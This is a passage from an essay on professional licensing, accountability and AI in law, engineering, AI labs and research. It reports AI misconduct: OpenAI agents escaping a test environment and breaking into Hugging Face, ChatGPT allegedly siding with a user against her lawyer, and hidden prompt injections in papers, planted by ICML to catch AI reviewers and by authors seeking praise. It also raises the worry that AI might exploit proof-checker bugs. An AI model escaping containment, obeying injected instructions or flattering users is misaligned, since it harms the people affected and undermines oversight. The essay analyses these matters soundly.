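The most important current case is the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, filed in Chicago in March 2026. Nippon had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre. When she later wanted to reopen it, her lawyer told her the settlement ruled this out. According to Nippon, she uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and it answered that she was. She dismissed her lawyer and represented herself. Nippon alleges that she used ChatGPT for 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then for a new lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Tuoi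 Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* reports that Nippon wants a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois's law on unauthorized practice, plus $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company describes ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice but predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Kalish accuses OpenAI of making claims that contradict each other. That is a little unfair, since a law library also helps people sue without having any intent. Nippon argues more convincingly that the defendant is OpenAI, and that a company is responsible for the tool it sells. Nippon also cites OpenAI's own description of agents that hacked another company while "hyperfocused" on a goal.

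The argument over intent matters mainly for Nippon's other claims, that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and helped Dela Torre abuse the courts. The unauthorized practice claim depends more on what the service does. People may represent themselves and use books and forms, but an unlicensed friend may not draft their motions. If ChatGPT is like a book, Dela Torre wrote the filings and OpenAI did nothing unlawful under this rule, but if it is like the friend, OpenAI practised law. The friend seems the closer comparison, because ChatGPT applied the law to one person's facts and produced documents for her to file. Fraser notes that long before chatbots, California case law treated software that made automated, customised suggestions for court forms as legal practice. But Nippon made its case harder by suing under Illinois's older statute, written for unlicensed individuals, and leaving out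 the 1917 law on corporations.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have barred people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Unlicensed Law Practice* (2026). Few people who need help with an eviction notice will read the terms, and even fewer will hire a lawyer because of them.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a person's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI, because Claude is not an attorney. Courts disagree about whether a separate protection for material prepared for litigation covers such exchanges. Someone who confides in a chatbot may therefore have to hand the conversation over to the other side in a legal case.

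### The people without a lawyer

The strongest objection to the rule is that it protects people from bad legal help but leaves them without any help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for poor Americans, estimated in 2022 that they got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Many now turn to AI. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people who represent themselves.

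A Utah Supreme Court committee's draft report, in *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), finds that prosecutions for unauthorized practice of law are uncommon but that the risk still deters investors and legal aid groups. The committee also heard about two New York tools, one that helps tenants with poor housing conditions and one that helps recover security deposits. Both might have to shut down under a proposed state law restricting AI-generated professional advice.

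The draft also cites scholars who found that complaints about unauthorized practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers. MillerKing was a law firm, and Nippon was the opponent of the person who supposedly got the bad advice. This fits Friedman's account of licensing but is not conclusive, because on Arrow's account clients may not know enough to complain. If Nippon's allegations are true, Dela Torre's lawyer had told her the truth, and she left that lawyer to rely on a chatbot that agreed with her.

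Enforcement of unauthorized-practice rules has also been selective, which is hard to justify as protecting the public. Tax software applies the law to a customer's figures and produces a legal document. In some states that would count as practicing law, yet nobody proposes to ban the software.

In August 2020, Utah's court had opened its own sandbox, separate from the state programme that approved Doctronic, to allow services that would otherwise count as unauthorized practice. It approved only one service with little or no lawyer involvement, and that service never launched. When capable AI became available about five years later, companies offered it directly to consumers without asking the court for permission.

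The committee's draft now recommends exempting legal software from the rule if the software carries certain disclaimers. Texas law has a similar exemption. Colorado's lawyer regulator has instead made a three-year promise not to prosecute services that meet its conditions. These include oversight by a lawyer or some other quality check, a clear statement that the provider is not a lawyer, and transparent privacy practices.

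Such exemptions would help the tenants' tools, and they reflect what people already do. But a disclaimer moves most of the responsibility to the user, who knows the least. The committee notes that an injured user could sue the company, but people who can't afford a lawyer for their original problem may not be able to afford one for that either. Colorado's condition of a quality check addresses this better than a warning label, though it places some burden on the cheapest tools.

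### Firms that regulators let in

England has less need for exemptions because it reserves far fewer legal tasks for authorised providers. Conducting a lawsuit requires authorisation, but almost anyone may sell ordinary legal advice. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first £2 reminder letter through to the small claims court.

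The regulator required several safeguards. Garfield's system may not suggest case law, which removes the main source of invented citations, and it takes no step until the client approves it. The client is not a qualified reviewer, but Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, checked every output at first and intended to move to samples later. Utah's prescription pilots move from full review to sampling in much the same way, but Utah promised not to discipline the physicians whose names appeared on Doctronic's renewals. At Garfield, named solicitors remain accountable to the regulator for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

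Most American states follow the ABA's Rule 5.4, which bars non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing legal fees. Its defenders say it keeps investors from influencing legal advice. Scholars have also pointed to its protectionist roots, since motoring clubs offered their members legal services before the rule existed. Arizona's supreme court abolished the rule from January 2021 and began to license "alternative business structures", firms in which non-lawyers may hold a stake. The accounting firm KPMG received a licence in 2025, and the AI company Eudia opened a law firm under one the same year.

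Non-lawyers who own such a firm may take its profits but may not practise law. Licensed people still provide the legal services, and each firm must appoint a compliance lawyer who answers to the court for its conduct. The court can also discipline the firm. Under these rules, an AI company can own the firm and pay the lawyers who check its product, which gives those lawyers a reason to check quickly.

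Both routes let AI do most of the work and keep a licensed person responsible for it. They also cost money that the maker of a general chatbot doesn't have to spend. A business can pay Garfield £2 for a reminder letter that solicitors are responsible for, or ask ChatGPT to write one without a lawyer.

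## Engineers, the personal seal and software without a licence

American engineers have to be involved much earlier than lawyers, who can generally meet their duty to check by reviewing a finished draft before filing it. An engineer who completes the plans for a bridge or a water plant stamps them with a seal showing the engineer's name and licence number. Public authorities generally won't approve such plans without a seal, so a firm that designs for the public needs a licensed engineer willing to put their name on the work.

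### What an engineer must do before sealing

State laws let engineers seal only work done under their "responsible charge". Many states draw on a model law from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of state licensing boards, which defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this strictly in *Responsible Charge*. The engineer must take part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or control the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews the drawings afterwards has not been in responsible charge, even if the drawings are good.

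States add different details to the definition. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the acts that count as evidence, including choosing the method, setting quality controls, talking to clients and correcting errors in calculations. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* also requires engineers to keep records showing that they supervised regularly and effectively. That requirement could matter a good deal with AI, because an engineer would need records to show an inspector, such as the constraints they set for the software and the changes they made to its designs.

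North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), removed the word "employee" from its rule on supervision and now requires full professional knowledge and control of the work. That wording applies equally well to work done by an employee, a contractor or a program. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work in its definition of responsible charge, but the California Business and Professions Code defines the term as independent control and judgment, unrelated to financial liability. British medicine makes a similar separation between the person who decides and the party who pays.

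An engineer who seals unsupervised work can lose the right to practise. NCEES's *Model Law* (1999) lists penalties ranging from a reprimand or fine to probation, suspension and revocation of the licence. The best-known American case followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, doubling the load on a critical connection. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, had left the project to another engineer at his firm, Daniel Duncan, and neither had calculated whether the connection would hold. Both lost their Missouri licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Since trusting a qualified colleague did not excuse Gillum, trusting a program would be very unlikely to excuse an engineer.

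### Engineer A's report and drawings

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which issues opinions on how the society's code applies to specific situations, considered generative AI in Case 24-02. The society announced the case in September 2025 as one of five new ones (*PE Matters*, 2025). The board can't take away anyone's licence, but its reasoning is the most detailed that American engineers have on the subject.

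NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes a licensed environmental engineer, Engineer A, who had two jobs for one client. The first was a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had monitored for over a year. The second was a set of plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater system. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired. So Engineer A used AI tools, one of them new and unfamiliar, to draft both documents.

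Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and running searches to check that the text was not copied. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though it seemed to have two different authors. The client also found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

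The board judged the report partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had verified the text, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into the AI system without permission and had not cited the technical sources.

The board's reasoning about privacy is weak. It treated entering data into an "open-source" tool as much the same as publishing it. But anyone can run open-source software on their own computer, so the data need not leave the office, whereas a closed commercial service may keep everything a user types. Engineers should ask where the data goes, and the board's wording could steer them towards the riskier product.

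The board concluded that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. It compared the software to an engineering intern. An engineer should give the software guidelines and constraints at the start, scrutinize its work at least as closely as a person's, challenge its recommendations, and accept a design only after understanding it.

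NSPE's definition rules out review after the fact, so even a flawless check of the finished plans would not have been enough if Engineer A had had no part in designing them. Yet the board accepted the report, which Engineer A had produced mostly by writing a few prompts and carefully checking the result. Treating the two differently is defensible if drafting a report is mainly writing, while each dimension on a plan is an engineering decision. But this distinction will be hard to maintain once a single system analyses the data, chooses the design and writes the explanation.

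The comparison with an intern also makes the board's position on disclosure inconsistent. In its discussion, the board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" the documents, so the duty to credit others' work warranted telling the client. In its conclusions, it compared AI to other design software and found no duty to disclose its use unless the contract required it. The board never settled whether AI is more like an intern, whose work an engineer must credit, or a tool such as a calculator, which needs no credit. It did recommend that engineers consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

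The client, not the engineer, caught the errors. A water company with its own technical staff might catch such errors regularly, but a town council buying a footbridge probably could not. Arrow's case for licensing is strongest for clients like the council, and it depends on the engineer doing more than Engineer A did.

### Old rules for a new tool

The board could decide the case without any new rule. In Case 90-6, about 35 years earlier, it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design if the work was under their direction and control. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then offered design services in a field where they had no experience. The board found this unethical and wrote that technology must never replace engineering judgment. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A was competent, but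 didn't check carefully enough.

Licensing boards have mostly taken the same approach. In 2024 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised that AI software is a tool and that neither the state's practice laws nor the board's rules directly ban it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying has adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in both fields (NCEES, 2025). Engineering companies also worry about commercial risks. *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), from ACEC, an association of engineering firms, warns that AI may invent facts and sources, though human review may reduce such mistakes, and that firms generally can't copyright purely AI-generated content.

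Treating AI as a tool avoids the argument over whether a machine may hold a licence, which has taken up so much of the AMA's time. It also lets engineers automate nearly all the work they seal. The main question then becomes how many designs one engineer can supervise. Suppose an engineer used to direct four junior staff who produced two designs a month, and now directs software that produces 40. The definition of responsible charge doesn't limit that number, but it does require the engineer to be personally involved in each design. At some point an honest engineer would have to stop sealing designs, even though less honest engineers could earn more by continuing.

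### Where no seal is required

Many engineers never seal anything. Under the industrial exemption, many states let a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence, as long as they don't offer engineering services directly to the public. An engineer who designs a car's brakes for the carmaker usually doesn't need a licence, for example, but one who designs a public footbridge does. This helps explain why licences are much rarer in engineering than in medicine or law.

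One reasonable argument for the exemption is that a carmaker can build prototypes, crash them and correct the design before selling a million copies, whereas a city builds a bridge once. Manufacturers also have to answer for defects and often satisfy a safety regulator. But the argument depends on the company testing properly, and it is weaker for work that, like a bridge, is built only once. After gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley in 2018, federal investigators urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for public utilities and require an engineer's seal on their drawings. The state soon required a professional engineer to approve gas work that could endanger the public.

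The exemption sharply limits how far the seal can slow automation. A manufacturer can release a part designed by AI without a licensed engineer's approval, because it never needed that approval for parts designed by people. Its managers may require careful review, but they can drop that requirement when it becomes expensive.

### The exam that hardly anyone took

Software engineers had a chance to become licensed. Texas began licensing them in 1998, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In 2007, a group that included NSPE, the Texas licensing board and two bodies of the electrical engineers' association IEEE began promoting licensing elsewhere to protect public health and safety. A national exam followed in 2013.

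The NCEES software engineering exam had 81 candidates over five sittings, an average of about 16. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped the software exam after April 2019.

Part of the trouble was that candidates first had to pass a general test of engineering fundamentals, and IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. Those who had the background could take the computer engineering exam instead, as they still can. But the larger problem was probably one that Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, identified: few people will sit a professional exam if licensing boards don't regulate the work. Software engineers could already do the same work without a licence,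 so months of study for the exam would have given them no new right to practise.

Friedman observed that the demand for licensing comes from the occupation itself. In software engineering, the professional bodies wanted a licence but most practitioners showed no interest, perhaps because they worked for companies, earned good money and had no need to keep others out of the field. We can therefore learn a lot about software engineers' incentives from the exam's failure, but very little about whether licensing them would make the public safer.

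Computing still has a code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's largest professional body, revised in 2018. Under the code, members should report signs of risks that could cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. But nobody needs to belong to the ACM to write software or train an AI model. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) proposes that people who design or oversee AI that directly affects public safety meet the standards of engineering licensure, but no American state requires a licence to build such a system.

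### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

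OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

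The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, his letter with Korbak and Wang, he also says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. OpenAI's stated reason in Wang's case was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

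OpenAI may be right about the policies. An AI company holds secrets that could help thieves or rivals, and disappearing messages erase the record of whether anyone shared them. But privacy-minded people routinely use disappearing messages, and the company has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct. Wang's dismissal in particular is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats people who talk to evaluators.

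The dispute shows why it matters who writes the rules. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the investigation, and they ask it to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. A licensed engineer has a standard that the employer did not write. NSPE's code forbids engineers to reveal a client's or employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code authorises it. If an engineer's judgment is overruled when lives are at risk, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

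A licence would not have stopped OpenAI from dismissing them. Companies dismiss licensed engineers too, and employed doctors face similar pressure. A licence might still have helped them afterwards, because a licensing board could have judged their conduct independently. Some courts also give weight to professional codes. In a 1980 case about a doctor at a drug company, New Jersey's supreme court accepted that such a code can sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal, though the doctor lost.

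Even so, a licence would fit this case imperfectly. METR is a private organisation that OpenAI invited in, so an engineer could not easily call it an "appropriate authority". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, has a similar gap. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not to a private evaluator. The researchers' main defence is also that they were doing the work OpenAI had assigned to them, rather than that they had a duty to speak out.

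For now, people who build AI mostly have to ask their employers for protection. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other channels fail. About half of the signatories stayed anonymous (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). On 29 October 2026, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a similar promise. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on the break-in revealed a lot, but METR could write it only because OpenAI opened its records.

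The lack of a licence also protects those who overrule a warning. According to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If such tests had needed an engineer's seal, an engineer could have refused, and the company would have had to find another engineer willing to risk their licence.

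## Researchers, authorship, peer review and machine-checked proof

Researchers, like the people who build AI, need no licence, so no board can strike them off for publishing a false result. Science instead relies on authors putting their names on papers, so that readers know whom to question and the committees that award jobs, grants and prizes can judge authors by their work. In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few researchers in the same field, usually unpaid, whether it should publish a paper. If an author turns out to have invented the data, the journal can retract the paper and the university can dismiss the author. The US government can also bar a researcher who committed misconduct from federal funding, usually for a few years, which comes close to losing a licence in fields where nobody can run a laboratory without grants.

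### Why journals refuse AI as an author

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a few papers listed it as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, responded that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They are also not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Researchers may use AI but have to disclose how. The American Mathematical Society adopted this statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

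The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, also rules out AI authors through its definition of authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all of it. A language model could arguably do the first two, but it can't be accountable for the paper. In January 2026, the committee expanded its guidance on AI into a separate section (ICMJE, 2026).

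In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) excludes AI systems from authorship, even those that can carry out research independently, because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Pennock says scientists who use such systems must oversee them, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions about the work from colleagues and the public.

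In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that science doesn't hold human authors to this standard either. He accepts that an AI cannot answer for a paper. But a paper from a particle-physics experiment may have thousands of authors, none of whom could defend every part of it, and a literal reading of the medical editors' last condition would leave it with no authors. Levy is right that human authors don't always understand the whole paper, but his argument is weaker on sanctions, because a physicist who can't explain the detector's software can still tell a journal who wrote it, and can still lose a job if the data are fake.

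COPE's legal argument rules out AI models as authors but not companies, which are legal entities. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI put only the company's name on the hundreds of mathematics papers it released in October 2026, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. OpenAI can own copyright, declare a conflict of interest and withdraw a paper, so it meets the legal conditions that a model fails. But a spokesperson explained the missing names by saying that one such paper came from "everyone at OpenAI". Readers therefore have nobody in particular to ask about the paper, and no mathematician's reputation suffers if it is wrong.

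The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026 and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. Credit and responsibility are becoming hard to keep together. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers pointed out that nobody had credited any human with OpenAI's disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture, and he thought this was correct. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that authorship had combined many things, including having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and being embarrassed by mistakes.

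Hexagon, a new server where mathematicians post papers before peer review, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the byline "Contributed by", and to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper the contributor understands. This is more honest than an ordinary byline, since someone can vouch for a result without pretending to have discovered it. But it also allows a contributor to take responsibility for a proof they admit they don't follow, and it is unclear what that responsibility would involve.

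### Papers that AI wrote

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI tested whether papers produced entirely by its AI system could pass peer review. With the organisers' permission, it submitted three to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, which Sakana judged would have rejected all three. The system also made citation errors, such as crediting a famous type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

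That October, researchers at Stanford held an online conference, Agents4Science, that reversed COPE's rule by requiring an AI as first author, though people could be co-authors. AI models reviewed the submissions, and human experts then judged the top ones. The organisers accepted 48 papers. Each paper came with a checklist of how much the humans and the AI had contributed at each stage.

AI research has since moved far beyond these experiments, with 722 mathematics papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release alone. COPE's argument concerns what happens after someone finds an error, so it doesn't depend on whether reviewers accept a paper. But part of the argument has become weaker. An AI agent can now explain a paper's method, quite possibly better than a professor who barely read the draft, so the ability to answer questions about the work no longer separates people from machines very well.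 The argument still holds in that a model has no career to lose, which was also the best reason for refusing AI a physician's licence.

If only people may sign a paper, readers depend on them to say what the AI did. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta, and Johannes Schmitt, another of the declaration's authors, says some researchers conceal it. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed disclosure, and he opens by listing the tasks for which he used a model, including searching for legal precedents. ICLR already requires disclosure and rejects papers without review for undisclosed extensive use of AI. The weakness of such rules is that disclosure invites extra scrutiny, which authors can usually avoid by staying silent.

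The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (2026) says that, as well as disclosing their use of AI, researchers must keep "epistemic control", meaning enough understanding to direct and criticise their own research. It also argues that science can accept only as much work as people can scrutinise, however much AI produces. Peer reviewers already have little spare capacity.

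### Grant applications and peer review

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has restricted the use of AI in both grant applications and their review. In 2023 it barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly because pasting an unpublished idea into an outside service breaches confidentiality. In 2025 it said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas. If it discovers the AI's role after making an award, it may refer the case for investigation as misconduct or end the grant. That year it also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit is probably more effective than the originality rule, because NIH can't easily tell who developed an idea.

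Many reviewers use AI regardless of the rules. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, more than half of researchers said they had used it in peer review. Pangram, which sells software trained to distinguish human from machine prose, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, the overall estimate would barely change, but about 600 people would be falsely accused. Detection software can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how common AI-written reviews are, but too unreliable to justify punishing individual reviewers.

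The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) needed rules on AI in peer review that it could enforce with penalties. For 2026 it offered reviewers a choice between using no AI and using it only to understand papers and polish their writing, and no reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI had to work without it. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* let authors insist on a review without AI, and held reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under either policy.

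The organisers then put an instruction in every submitted paper, invisible to human readers, telling any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a person would almost never write both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to use no AI. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 repeat offenders from the reviewer pool. Many of those caught were authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

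Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, and a person inspected every flagged case. The method misses far more cases than it wrongly flags. Most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could avoid detection by rewording the output, and news of the trick spread during the review period. The 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, are therefore best read as a minimum. Authors have also used hidden instructions to cheat. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

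The penalty was harsh on co-authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject a negligent reviewer's papers regardless of merit, so a doctoral student could lose a publication because a co-author pasted someone else's paper into a chatbot. Courts create a similar problem when they dismiss a client's case over a lawyer's invented citations. The organisers said they had not judged the quality of the reviews. They were punishing reviewers for breaking a promise, and defended this as protecting researchers' trust in one another.

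For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of roughly 23,000 papers one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI gave no score and recommended no decision. In the organisers' survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. These ratings don't show that the AI reviews led to better decisions, but the label at least lets a committee discount an AI review, which it can't do when a reviewer submits one as their own.

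Reviewers' incentives differ from those of the other professionals described so far. A radiologist replaced by software loses a fee, but an unpaid reviewer who hands the job to AI saves time. This may be why the defence of human review comes largely from authors and organisers, while many reviewers hand the work to AI.

### How the Riemann proof was certified

Mathematicians have deliberately handed some of their checking to machines. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof, written as code, against the rules of logic. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. A panel of 12 referees spent about four years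 on it and could report only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Writing a formal version that software could check then took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a short note that experts could not follow. One of them told Quanta that the code was the only reason to take the announcement seriously. A day later, the volunteers and developers of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the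 proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Software did most of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly what Mathlib calls the Riemann hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof, one of them in under 28 minutes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs many of these checks, which Sutherland ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

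People had to read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis to confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by it, because no program could check that. The statement is a few lines long, though it rests on the library's definition of the zeta function. One of its conditions looks odd because it excludes the number 1, where the function has no value, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formalization 16 months before the proof appeared, so experts had examined the statement before anyone had a proof to defend.

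Other results are harder to certify. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. The claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to make a statement too easy to prove, for example by adding a condition that no number satisfies, because the resulting theorem is true but applies to no numbers.

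Such a mistake can hide in the definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean" could easily have assumed so.

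The checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one to pass off a false proof. He has not seen an AI do this without being asked. His response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. So a Claude model helped find Alpöge's Riemann proof, and a checker that Claude had written helped certify it. Other checkers reduce this circularity. Lean's official checker verified con-leche's proof, and several unrelated checkers accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them by exploiting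 different bugs.

No journal referee took part. Mathematicians receive many supposed proofs of famous conjectures and normally use the author's reputation to decide which to read. With Lean, an unknown amateur with enough computing power could get the same certificate as an Anthropic employee. The people who write and vet Mathlib's definitions now matter most. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who include several of Lean's leading contributors, warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. They have an interest in keeping control of the library, but anyone can rerun their checks, while a patient has no comparable way to check a medical board's decision.

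The speed of the certification fits Arrow's view of gatekeeping better than Friedman's. Given strong evidence of reliability, mathematicians accepted a proof within a day, even though it threatened much of their prestige. But many of the certifiers had a stake in the result, because they build Lean and the proof was a major success for it.

### Correct but not yet understood

Days after the certification, Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge had first given a figure of more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, and he guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. His guess is plausible, because another AI-written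 formal proof, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning, according to Hales.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. This standard is too strict, because mathematicians have long accepted the four-colour theorem, although its 1976 proof relied on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases that nobody could check by hand. De Toffoli and Duede also concede that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. It seems better to say that a proof can provide certainty and explanation separately, and that Alpöge's provides a great deal of certainty but so far little explanation.

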